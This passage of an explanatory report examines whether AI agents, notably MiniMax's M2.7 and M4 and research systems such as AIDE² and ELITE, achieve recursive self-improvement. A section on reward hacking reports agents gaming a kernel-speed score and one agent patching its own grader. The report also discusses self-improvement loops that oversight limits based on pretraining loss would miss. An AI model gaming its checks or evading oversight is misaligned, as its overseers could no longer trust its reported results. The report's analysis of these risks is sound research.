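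A trend in one company's figure is more useful than a comparison between companies, provided the company keeps its definition fixed. Even then, the size of a rise can be misleading. A rise in the share of code written by AI from 80% to 90% looks small beside a rise from 10% to 50%, but it halves the share that people write.

### Agreement and self-interest

OpenAI and Anthropic used different methods, and both found that agents' share of the work increased greatly during 2026. Both described coding and debugging being automated first, then running and analysing experiments, with people still mostly choosing what to study. MiniMax's description of M2.7 fits this pattern. METR, which had no product to sell, also found that AI was probably speeding up progress at the one company it examined.

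But the agreement is weaker evidence than several independent tests would be, because all of the companies benefit from such reports. They sell the same kind of agent that their researchers use. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a post about what customers can do by spending more on its models. MiniMax also had investors to impress when it announced M2.7. Companies also choose which measures to publish, and one whose agents had slowed its researchers down would be unlikely to announce it.

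A developer that advertises fast research may also have a reason to keep its estimate of the speedup low, because its safety rules may impose new duties once its models speed up research by a certain amount. On the same day, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 its strongest model yet for accelerating AI research and classed it below its High threshold for self-improvement. These statements are compatible, but the first helps with sales and the second avoids obligations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which would mean more automation than Anthropic had acknowledged.

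For these reasons, the general claim that agents now do a large part of the routine work of AI research is well supported, much better than any company's percentage. The other accounts make MiniMax's description of what M2.7 did somewhat more credible, but not its 30–50% figure, because nobody has examined MiniMax as METR examined Anthropic.

Anthropic's figures also make it unlikely that M2.7 led 30–50% of the work of MiniMax's reinforcement learning team in Anthropic's sense of the word "led". Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its research in February 2026, a month before M2.7 came out, and Claude still hadn't reached 30–50% by August. M2.7 was somewhat weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, winning fewer medals in MiniMax's machine learning test. It is much more likely that most of MiniMax's 30–50% was what Anthropic would rate as collaboration.

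## What would make this recursive self-improvement, and has any system shown it?

An agent can help build better models without getting better at that work itself, and people disagree about whether this counts as recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compared definitions of the term in a July 2026 note for METR. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to better models. Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reserve it for fully autonomous progress. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential.

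M2.7 meets the loosest definition because it helped run experiments that feed into later models. It meets neither of the other two by MiniMax's own account, since people direct the research and the company doesn't report that progress is speeding up.

### Four conditions

The loosest definition would also cover a text editor whose programmers use it to write its next version. For improvements to build on each other, four things have to be true:

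1. The change lasts beyond the task that prompted it.
2. It affects the system that makes the improvements.
3. The gain holds on tasks that played no part in choosing the change.
4. The improved system is better than the old one at finding the next improvement.

Suppose an agent edits its harness so that it can read long error logs in full. The edit lasts if the agent saves it. It affects the improver if the same agent, in the same harness, goes on to make more edits. It holds on new tasks if full logs help with bugs the agent hasn't seen before. To meet the fourth condition, the agent would have to find better harness edits than before, not just fix bugs better, perhaps because it can now read the logs of its own failed experiments in full.

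M2.7's two kinds of work on MiniMax's systems do unevenly on this list:

| Condition | The 100 rounds of harness editing | The reinforcement learning team's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The change lasts | Yes, M2.7 kept the edits it judged useful | Yes, when a fix enters the shared code or an experiment shapes a released model |
| It affects the improver | Unclear, as MiniMax doesn't say which model or harness M2.7 itself used | Yes, if the next model takes over the agent's job |
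| The gain holds on new tasks | MiniMax reports no held-out test | M2.7 beats M2.5 on outside tests, but the agent's part in that is unknown |
| The improved system improves better | Not reported | Not reported |

The team's experiments are closer to recursive self-improvement than the 100 rounds are, even though people have a larger role in them. This is because the experiments can change a model's weights, and the resulting model can become the team's next agent.

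### Why one 30% gain isn't enough

MiniMax reported a 30% gain across all 100 rounds. If the company repeated the run, each time starting from the harness the last run produced, and every run improved performance by another 30%, performance after *n* runs would be 1.3ⁿ times the original, or about 13.8 times after ten.

Now suppose each run's gain is half the last, so the runs add 30%, 15%, 7.5% and so on. Performance after *n* runs is then

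1.3 × 1.15 × 1.075 × … × (1 + 0.3 / 2ⁿ⁻¹),

which never passes about 1.73.

| Runs | Every run adds 30% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 13.79 | 1.73 |

The two columns agree after one run, and one run is all MiniMax has reported. A second would start to tell them apart. (Performance here has to mean something without a ceiling, such as tasks completed per dollar. A score of 40% can't become 13.8 times as high.)

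Even a long series of gains wouldn't show whether the fourth condition is met. Improvements usually get harder to find, because the easy ones are found first. If an agent's gains stay at 30% while the problem gets harder, the agent may well be getting better at finding improvements. If its gains shrink, it may still be getting better, but too slowly to offset the added difficulty. To separate the agent's ability from the difficulty of the problem, researchers would have to give the old and new agents the same harness to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

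Economists have a way of writing the condition for a whole field. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. They then ask by what percentage the speed of progress, *Ȧ*, rises when *A* rises by 1%. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity, and this one has two parts:

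*E* = ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*).

The first part measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and it is well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips. The second part is the feedback loop through AI. It equals the effect of better algorithms on a model's capabilities, *C*, multiplied by the effect of those capabilities on the speed of research. If *E* is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If *E* is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding resources.

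Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first part of *E* is 0.5 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8%. If a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up research by 0.5%, then *E* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and each doubling of *A* lowers its growth rate by about 7%. If the same gain speeds up research by 0.7%, *E* is 1.06, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 4%. A laboratory could have fully automated its research and still be in the first situation, where the growth rate falls.

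### From proofs to trial and error

The idea of a compounding loop goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 gave the idea a precise rule. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Such a machine would never need to test a change, but useful proofs of this kind are almost never available. Nobody can prove, for instance, that a reworded instruction will make a language model fix more bugs.

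Later systems replaced the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and uses their benchmark scores to choose which to develop further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses agents by how well their descendants score. Suppose one agent scores 65% but its descendants average 62%, while another scores 60% and its descendants average 70%. The Darwin machine would tend to select the first agent and the Huxley machine the second, so the Huxley machine is at least designed to meet the fourth condition.

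Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, the same month as M2.7, popularized a simpler loop. An agent edits the code that trains a model, runs the training and keeps the edit if the model's test loss falls. This improves the model being trained but not the agent doing the research, so the loop doesn't meet the second condition.

### Agents that rewrite a harness

The most thorough test so far comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a problem with a measurable score, such as training a model, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the inner agent's code and results, rewrites the code and tries the new version on the same set of problems. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if it scores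 higher on data that the inner agent can't see. The language models' weights don't change in either loop.

Over eight days without human help, the outer agent produced 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new best, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took its engineers two years to develop, scored 0.749. Two further runs had two and four successful rewrites.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent switched between five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and worked from a short summary instead. Its prompts were about one-seventh as long on MLE-bench and about one-fiftieth as long on two other benchmarks, so the same money could buy more attempts.

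These gains held on four benchmarks not used in the run, where the final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent. One of them, a weather-forecasting problem, was unlike anything in the set used for selection. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last rewrites didn't help everywhere.

During those eight days, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, so the agent it was editing improved but the editor didn't. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test", which is close to the comparison that the fourth condition needs. They had the edited agent's version from step 47 and the production agent each try to improve the same agent, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 with the self-improved editor and 0.782 with the production agent. The self-improved editor got near its final score after about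 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show a difference.

The test was demanding because it compared the self-improved agent with the best human design, not with the simple agent it started from. If that simple agent would have been a worse editor than either, the ability to improve grew during the eight days, even though it hadn't yet surpassed that of Weco's engineers.

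*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that chooses changes to its harness without scoring them on tasks. In each generation, a model proposes seven improvements to the current agent's code and builds each one separately. It then reads all seven programs and combines the compatible ideas into one new version. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new version runs.

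The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, giving all three the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same starting harness. The two older methods chose changes based on scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. None of the methods used the other two benchmarks during development.

| Harness | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
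|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin machine gained almost 27 points on the tasks it used for selection and nothing on the others. MiniMax's 100 rounds also scored each edit on an evaluation set, so M2.7's 30% gain could be limited to that set. That isn't certain, because the older methods' gains carried over better to other tasks when Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen-3.7-Plus, though still less well than ELITE's.

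ELITE's progress looks more like the shrinking gains in the example than the constant ones. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first successful update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added 5 points. But when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 an already well-established harness, the first update added only 1.6 points, and later ones brought the total gain to 11.7 points. They didn't test whether a late agent edits the same harness better than an early one, so neither pattern shows whether the ability to make improvements grew.

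*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested harness rewriting on OpenClaw, which is much larger than the software most researchers use. The system collects conversations in which the agent did badly, has a coding agent rewrite the harness, and replays the same conversations to check whether the problem is gone. The average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one cycle, the only one run. As with M2.7's loop, the gain was measured on the same failures the edits were meant to fix.

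In their November study of autoresearch harnesses, Tam and colleagues made the changes themselves. Digests of past attempts helped on machine learning competitions and helped more on a test of writing fast chip programs, with gains of up to 19.2%. The agent also wrote skills for itself as it worked. Deleting skills it hadn't used for five rounds raised scores by 4.1% on average, more than merging similar skills or turning the best ones into permanent rules. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, used about one skill in every two attempts, while the weakest used six or seven in each attempt.

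Tam and colleagues emptied the skill library before each new task, so the agent carried nothing from one task to the next. They also chose the final design themselves. The final test only partly measures how well that design works on new tasks, because six of the ten competitions they used to compare designs were low-complexity, like the 22 Lite competitions in the test. The study is useful for designing a better loop, but it doesn't test whether a loop's improvements compound.

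### Models that edit their own weights

In all of these experiments the weights stayed fixed. Two papers from November 2026 went further and let a model change its own.

Ordinary training uses gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked gradient calculations and gave Qwen3.5-27B a programming session in which it could read its own weights, overwrite them and test the result on practice problems. Before submitting an edit, the model received the edited model's score on a reserved set of problems and could withdraw the edit. It did so in five of the first eight sessions. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen maths problems.

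That edit made one uniform change to a setting in many of the network's layers, and fewer answers hit the length limit as a result. The original model sometimes got stuck, and on one problem it repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. Much of the gain may therefore come from finishing more answers, with little change in how well the model does maths.

Fan and colleagues show that the accuracy of the latest submitted version rose over the eight sessions, but every session started again from the original weights. The model that made the best edit, in session 8, was the same model that had started session 1, so the second condition fails and the gains could not compound. Their comparison of model sizes offers a hint about the fourth condition. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and only the 27-billion-weight model improved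 itself. If that pattern continues, more capable models should be better at editing themselves, though the evidence comes from four models in one family.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) let the edited model make the next edit. In each of five generations, the current version of Qwen3.8-27B studied its own right and wrong answers and wrote eight candidate changes to its weights. The researchers' program scored the candidates on 500 hidden maths problems and merged the best one if it was an improvement.

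The gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points. With four answers per problem, that is 24, 10, 2, 14 and 0 more correct answers out of 2,000. On 500 other problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Each editor was the product of earlier edits, so the loop is complete, but the gains were small and mostly shrank.

Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model "remains an effective editor of its own weights", which is weaker than claiming that it became a better editor. Later editors could also read a history of every earlier attempt, so the 0.70-point gain in the fourth generation might be due to the longer history. Zhang and Li could test this by giving the original model the same history and asking it to edit the fourth generation's weights.

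| System | What changed | Who made the next change | Gain on new tasks | Better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7, 100 rounds | Harness | M2.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| AIDE² | Harness | Weco's production agent | Yes, on four benchmarks | Tested, inconclusive |
| ELITE | Harness | The same model, starting from the new code | Yes, on two benchmarks | Not tested |
| MOSS | Harness | Nobody, as there was one cycle | Not reported | Not tested |
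| Fan and colleagues | Weights | The original model | Yes, on maths problems | Not tested |
| Zhang and Li | Weights | The edited model | Yes, 1.45 points | Not tested separately |

None of these systems has met all four conditions. The first three no longer look especially hard, and Zhang and Li's small loop meets all three. The best evidence for the fourth is AIDE²'s tie with a human-designed editor.

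### What checking costs

One reason the evidence is so thin is that testing an improver takes so many runs. To score a single editor in the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues had to have it make 50 rewrites and run each on a whole set of research problems. Because luck affects both loops, they would need to repeat this many times to get a conclusive answer, and they describe the cost as prohibitive.

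In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the "tax" of self-improvement, which is the number of tokens an agent spends on improving itself rather than on its tasks. They gave agents a series of tasks and let several methods update the agent's harness, skills or memory along the way. They compared these with a very simple method. After every four tasks, the model looks at the ones it failed and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it reads before each new task.

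These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 command-line tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens spent on tasks | Tokens spent on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| Simple note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |
| Meta-Harness (edits the harness) | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |
| RRSI (edits the harness) | 74.2% | 187 million | 418 million |
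| EvoSkill (writes skills) | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million |

Across two models and two sets of tasks, the note matched or beat the three elaborate methods and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Testing old and new versions took 74.8% of Meta-Harness's improvement tokens, 78.1% of EvoSkill's and 93.6% of RRSI's.

The accuracy differences are small (78.7% and 77.5% of 89 tasks are 70 and 69 tasks), and each method worked through the tasks in only one order. The short series also favours methods that use few tokens up front. In the table, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens on the tasks than the note did, or 0.34 million per task. If that saving continued and the harness needed no more updates, it would offset the 578 million tokens after about 1,700 tasks. An individual user might never run that many, but a company that runs the same harness for thousands of customers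 could do so in a day. A token-intensive search like M2.7's 100 rounds could therefore be worthwhile for MiniMax if the gain is real.

ELITE doesn't score tasks, and it finished in 4.9 hours for about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin machine. But it can't detect when an update makes the harness worse, as two of the five updates did in the run that was closely examined. When Ren and colleagues removed even the simple checks that a new version runs properly, the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting harness's 62.7%.

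### When the score stops meaning what it should

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that raise the score without doing the job better, which researchers call reward hacking. To measure it, Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up a model's kernels, showing them only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether the speed-up remained.

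The starting agent hacked the score in 21 of 38 tests (55%), compared with 12 (32%) for the final agent and 39% for Weco's production agent. So self-improvement didn't make the problem worse here and may have reduced it, though the final agent's results were still misleading about a third of the time. The design of AIDE² probably helped, because the agent never saw the data used to decide whether to keep a rewrite.

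Even so, one of the seven successful rewrites shows how hard it is to keep an agent away from its own grader. The scoring program for one task crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that fixed it. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can repair its grader could also learn to make it more lenient.

M2.7 had more control over its results than any agent in AIDE², because it decided which edits to keep. MiniMax doesn't describe any safeguard to stop the model from keeping an edit that only looked good.

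### Compute, people and the forecasts

How far a loop could go also depends on computing power. Developers can make a better model by training with more computation or by finding better algorithms, and an AI researcher could do only the second by thinking harder. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He added that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an outside estimate that the training compute needed to reach the same ability falls about sixfold each year. Estimates vary with the measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did, or about 2.5-fold a year.

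AI researchers may still need more chips to keep progress going. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat how much a chip shortage would limit progress as one of the main open questions. A shortage would matter less if smarter agents can learn more from each experiment. But if every good idea needs its own large test run, agents that have ideas ten times as fast will mostly wait for chips to test them, and self-improvement will gain less from each further increase in their speed.

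In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, published within days of the M2.7 announcement, Lambert argues that several such obstacles will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and expects them to take over much of the engineering, but he thinks each turn of the loop loses something to friction.

Part of that friction is that agents are good at improving one number, such as test loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures. Lambert recalls similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, but it never changed his job. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects models to reach the same limit because they tend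 to have similar ideas. Companies will also keep deciding for themselves who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

The experiments since then support parts of this. Apart from ELITE, every system in the table above judged its changes by results on a set of tasks. But AIDE²'s success with weather forecasting shows that what an agent learns from a narrow set of scores can be useful well outside it. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is faster than a linear trend, although METR adds that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. A single doubling, like MiniMax's 30%, is also consistent with both a loop whose gains keep compounding and one whose gains soon dwindle.

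Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate which of these is more likely. Using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9% since coding agents came into use, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. They stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising. In the July note, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

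Clark puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. If he uses the term as he and Favaro do, to mean full automation, then he and Lambert could both be right. AI could take over all the work of AI research by then, but each improvement could still be harder than the last, so progress would continue without runaway acceleration.

Kaplan wrote that, given how uncertain researchers are about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss wouldn't reflect changes from harness editing or reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could run AIDE² or ELITE for months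 without its loss changing.

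## Did MiniMax's later models benefit?

MiniMax writes in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* that the gains from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7 on agent benchmarks "already reflect" self-evolution. If M2.7's work also helped its successors, M3 (June 2026) or M4 (December 2026) should show some benefit. But MiniMax changed much else over the same period, and M3 disappointed many of its users.

### From M2 to M2.7

The technical report compares M2, M2.5 and M2.7 on eleven benchmarks. Every score rose over the series, by between 11 and 33.8 points. For seven of the benchmarks, the report gives enough numbers to work out how much of the rise came with each model:

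| Benchmark | M2 | M2.5 | M2.7 | Gain, M2 to M2.5 | Gain, M2.5 to M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 32.3 | 1.5 |
| Toolathlon (use of many tools) | 18.8 | 38.3 | 46.3 | 19.5 | 8.0 |
| MLE Bench Lite (machine learning) | 40.0 | 51.5 | 66.6 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Wide Search (web research) | 62.3 | 70.3 | 75.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 78.0 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
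| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 61.0 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 34.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |

MiniMax describes this as steady improvement at every release, "rather than concentrating in any single checkpoint", but two of the rows don't fit that description. Nearly all of the GDPval-AA gain came with M2.7. Most of the improvement on BrowseComp came earlier, though MiniMax took M2's score from an earlier published result, so the test conditions may have differed. M2.7 can't have caused M2.5's jump in web research, although older models may have helped with some of the debugging.

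The seven scores rose by an average of 11.9 points from M2 to M2.5 and 8.0 points from M2.5 to M2.7. M2.5 came out 109 days after M2, and M2.7 came out 33 days after M2.5, so the scores rose about twice as fast per day in the later period. This is the best sign of acceleration in MiniMax's figures, but it is weak because MiniMax may have started work on M2.7 well before it released M2.5. The average also leaves out software engineering tests where M2.7 scored only slightly higher than M2.5, such as SWE-bench Pro (0.8 points) and Multi-SWE-bench (1.4 points).

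MiniMax says that scores rose more where it had invested more in training data. The largest gains came where it had added new kinds of training tasks, including web research, tool use and machine learning engineering. M2.7's largest gain over M2.5 was 23.2 points, on an internal test of building financial models in Excel. To make training tasks for spreadsheet work, MiniMax had an agent carry out operations on a real workbook, used the results as answers, and then wrote questions to fit them, so a program could check the model's work against known answers.

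The M2 models also learned web research and office work from successful attempts by "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which MiniMax doesn't name. A model can improve a lot by copying a stronger one without contributing to its own development.

MiniMax had also built Forge, the reinforcement learning system it introduced publicly with M2.5. Many attempts at a task begin with the same text, and Forge processes that text once instead of once per attempt. MiniMax says this makes training up to 40 times as fast, which would let it do far more reinforcement learning on the same chips.

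Comparing the finished models can't separate these causes. Agents also built much of the training data, for instance by writing the scripts that get old software projects running again, so some of the benefit of better data is due to AI. MiniMax could measure the agent's share by logging every fix and setting that M2.7 contributed, then repeating the training without them, but it hasn't reported such a run.

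### M3 and the setback

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026 and presented it as the first open-weights model to combine strong coding and agent work, input of up to a million tokens, and the ability to handle images and video as well as text. MiniMax did not list self-evolution, the headline of the M2.7 announcement, among these abilities.

The million-token input depends on a new form of attention, the part of a network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the computation grows with the square of the text's length. M3 first picks out the relevant blocks of text and attends only to those. At a million tokens, this cuts the computation per token to a twentieth of what the previous generation needed. To improve M3's coding, MiniMax also built a simulator of a developer who clarifies requests, gives feedback and switches tasks within one session.

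M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 56.2% for M2.7. That gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the 3.6-point difference that changing the harness made to M2.5's score on a related test. M3 is also nearly twice as large as M2.7. *MiniMax M3 AWQ INT4*, the page for a compressed copy of the model, lists about 428 billion weights, with 23 billion active for each token. The page also states that M3 was trained on a mixture of text, images and video from the first step. MiniMax therefore couldn't have made M3 just by training M2.7 further, and it may have started work on M3 before M2.7 was ready to help.

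Users reacted badly to M3, partly because of its price. *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026) reports that MiniMax raised prices on launch day without warning, and many customers found out only when their usage allowance ran out. Many also thought the model was worse than they had expected. MiniMax's shares fell 15.71% on launch day, to HK$708. They had peaked at HK$1,330 on 18 March, the day MiniMax announced M2.7, and by 27 July they were down to HK$186. Part of that fall came after 9 July, when restrictions on selling a large block of shares expired, so the drop doesn't measure the quality of M3.

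Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, gave his account of the setback at an event for business partners on 6 December, three days after the M4 launch. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) reports him saying that only one department had been working on language models when MiniMax developed M3. Yan decided that a large-model company should put everyone to work on the language model, and the whole company worked only on that for the next five months.

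Yan said the recovery came mainly from this clearer goal, not from a sudden breakthrough in any one technique. MiniMax also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the year, including its computing clusters, storage and sandboxes (the isolated environments in which agents attempt tasks).

Yan, a founder speaking just after a successful launch, had reasons to tell a neat story of decline and recovery, but no obvious reason to play down self-evolution. If agents had been doing most of the research, moving more people onto the language model should have mattered less. His explanation suggests that people were still a bottleneck at MiniMax in the summer of 2026, as they would be if M2.7 did 30–50% of one team's workflow and people did the rest.

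### What early versions of M4 did

MiniMax described a broader role for AI when it released M4. According to 凤凰网科技, the company said early versions of the model had been deeply involved in post-training research, including constructing data, iterating on reinforcement learning, optimising infrastructure and monitoring training. About 15% of the computing power for post-training research went to having these models improve themselves and their successors.

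This work covers at least part of two stages, data construction and model training, that MiniMax forecast in March would one day run without people. But MiniMax describes the early versions as participants, so although its models now do a wider range of the forecast work, it isn't clear that they do it more autonomously.

Data construction could be the most important addition, because it lets a model affect the next version's weights. 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the system that produced M4's reinforcement learning tasks. Each task consists of a request, an environment to work in and a checker that scores the result. An automatic quality-control process, divided between an author, a solver and a reviewer, then removes tasks whose checker is too lenient, rejects valid solutions or can be cheated. The system also looks for the model's weak points,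 partly from records of failed work.

Suppose an early version of M4 often scrambles the dates when it merges two spreadsheets. The system could build a hundred tasks around that mistake, and MiniMax could train the next version on them. This training would change the model's weights, unlike M2.7's 100 rounds of harness editing. 雷峰网 doesn't specify which models fill the three roles or how much people intervene, so it's unclear how much of this process early versions of M4 carried out.

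### What the 15% measures

The 15% is better defined than the 30–50% figure for M2.7, because it has a unit (computing power) and a denominator (post-training research). But it's unclear what MiniMax counts towards it. If an agent uses 10 chip-hours to plan and monitor an experiment that takes another 990, MiniMax could count the agent's 10 chip-hours or all 1,000.

If MiniMax's 15% counts whole experiments, agents were involved in about a seventh of the research, measured by computing. If it counts only the computing that runs the agents, 15% would be very heavy use, since most of the computing in this kind of research normally goes to the experiments. We can't compare either version with 30–50% of a team's workflow, so the lower number doesn't mean that MiniMax automated less of its research for M4 than for M2.7.

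The figure also leaves out pretraining. If post-training research uses about the same share of MiniMax's research and development computing as reinforcement learning and evaluation do (30–40%), the 15% is 4.5–6% of the total.

MiniMax also uses the term "RSI" in the M4 announcement, listing it between domain knowledge and chip design among the tasks on which it says M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. RSI here is a category of test, as it is in OpenAI's RSI Index, so a high score would show that M4 is good at research tasks but not that it had improved itself.

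### Other reasons for M4 to be better

M4 is a far larger model than its predecessors:

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Total weights | Active weights per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 18 March | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion |
| M3 | 1 June | 428 billion | 23 billion |
| M4 | 3 December | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion |

M4 has about 12 times as many weights as M2.7 and uses almost seven times as many for each token. The compute needed to train on each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights used, so MiniMax used much more compute per token to train M4. We would expect a model this much larger to do better even if no AI had helped develop it.

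MiniMax also used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) calls large-scale reinforcement learning the "core engine" behind the model's gains and describes running it on clusters of 10,000 chips.

The training method was also new. Starting from one base model, MiniMax trained specialists on 28 separate tracks, often in parallel on different clusters, and then merged their skills into a single model. During merging, the general model attempts a task and the relevant specialist scores each token of the attempt. 雷峰网 reports that MiniMax began with short stretches of each attempt and gradually lengthened them. In tests, this roughly matched the specialists' performance while using about 40% of the computing that full-length attempts would have needed.

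Early versions of M4 may have contributed to some of this, since MiniMax says they worked on reinforcement learning and infrastructure. But Yan said MiniMax began designing M4 a year before releasing it, so the design work started about three months before M2.7 came out. M2.7 therefore had little chance to influence the decision to build such a model, though it could have helped build it.

### Did progress speed up?

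M2.7's score of 50 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in March isn't directly comparable with M3's 19 and M4's 47, because it comes from an older version of the index and the newer tests are much harder. labindex's *minimax m3* gives M3 a score of 44 on version 4.1, compared with 19 on the current version. M2.7 would presumably lose many points too, so its higher score doesn't mean it's better than M4.

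IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) gives scores for both M3 and M4 on the current index, so the two can be compared. M4 scored 28 points higher, a very large rise, and much of it comes from tests that M3 could hardly do. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, M3 solved 2% of the tasks and M4 solved 56%. On a related test of scientific work, the score rose from under 1% to 43%. If all nine tests in the index counted equally, these two would account for about 11 of the 28 points.

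Artificial Analysis also recorded 143 million output tokens for M4 over the whole index, about twice the median for comparable models. M4's score ties it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so MiniMax has caught up with its Chinese rival Moonshot.

Releases haven't sped up either. M2.7 came out 33 days after M2.5, M3 came 75 days after M2.7, and M4 came 185 days after M3. But larger models take longer to build, and M4 might have taken even longer without the agents' help.

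The sequence of models doesn't look like the product of a compounding loop. M2.7 was a clear improvement on M2.5, M3 disappointed its users, and M4 made a large jump after a reorganisation and with many times more weights. MiniMax has kept using models in its research and has given them a wider range of work, but its results don't show how much this has improved its models.

M4.1 probably won't settle the question. IT之家 reports that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said the company was already developing M4.1 and had found a way to scale up reinforcement learning further. 橘AI's *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), a review on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that MiniMax plans to raise reinforcement learning from 20% to 50% of pre-training compute. If M4.1 is much better than M4, the extra training could explain the gain as well as any help from M4. MiniMax could test this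 better by training two models of the same size with the same computing budget and letting agents help develop only one.

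## How much AI research can models do in outside tests?

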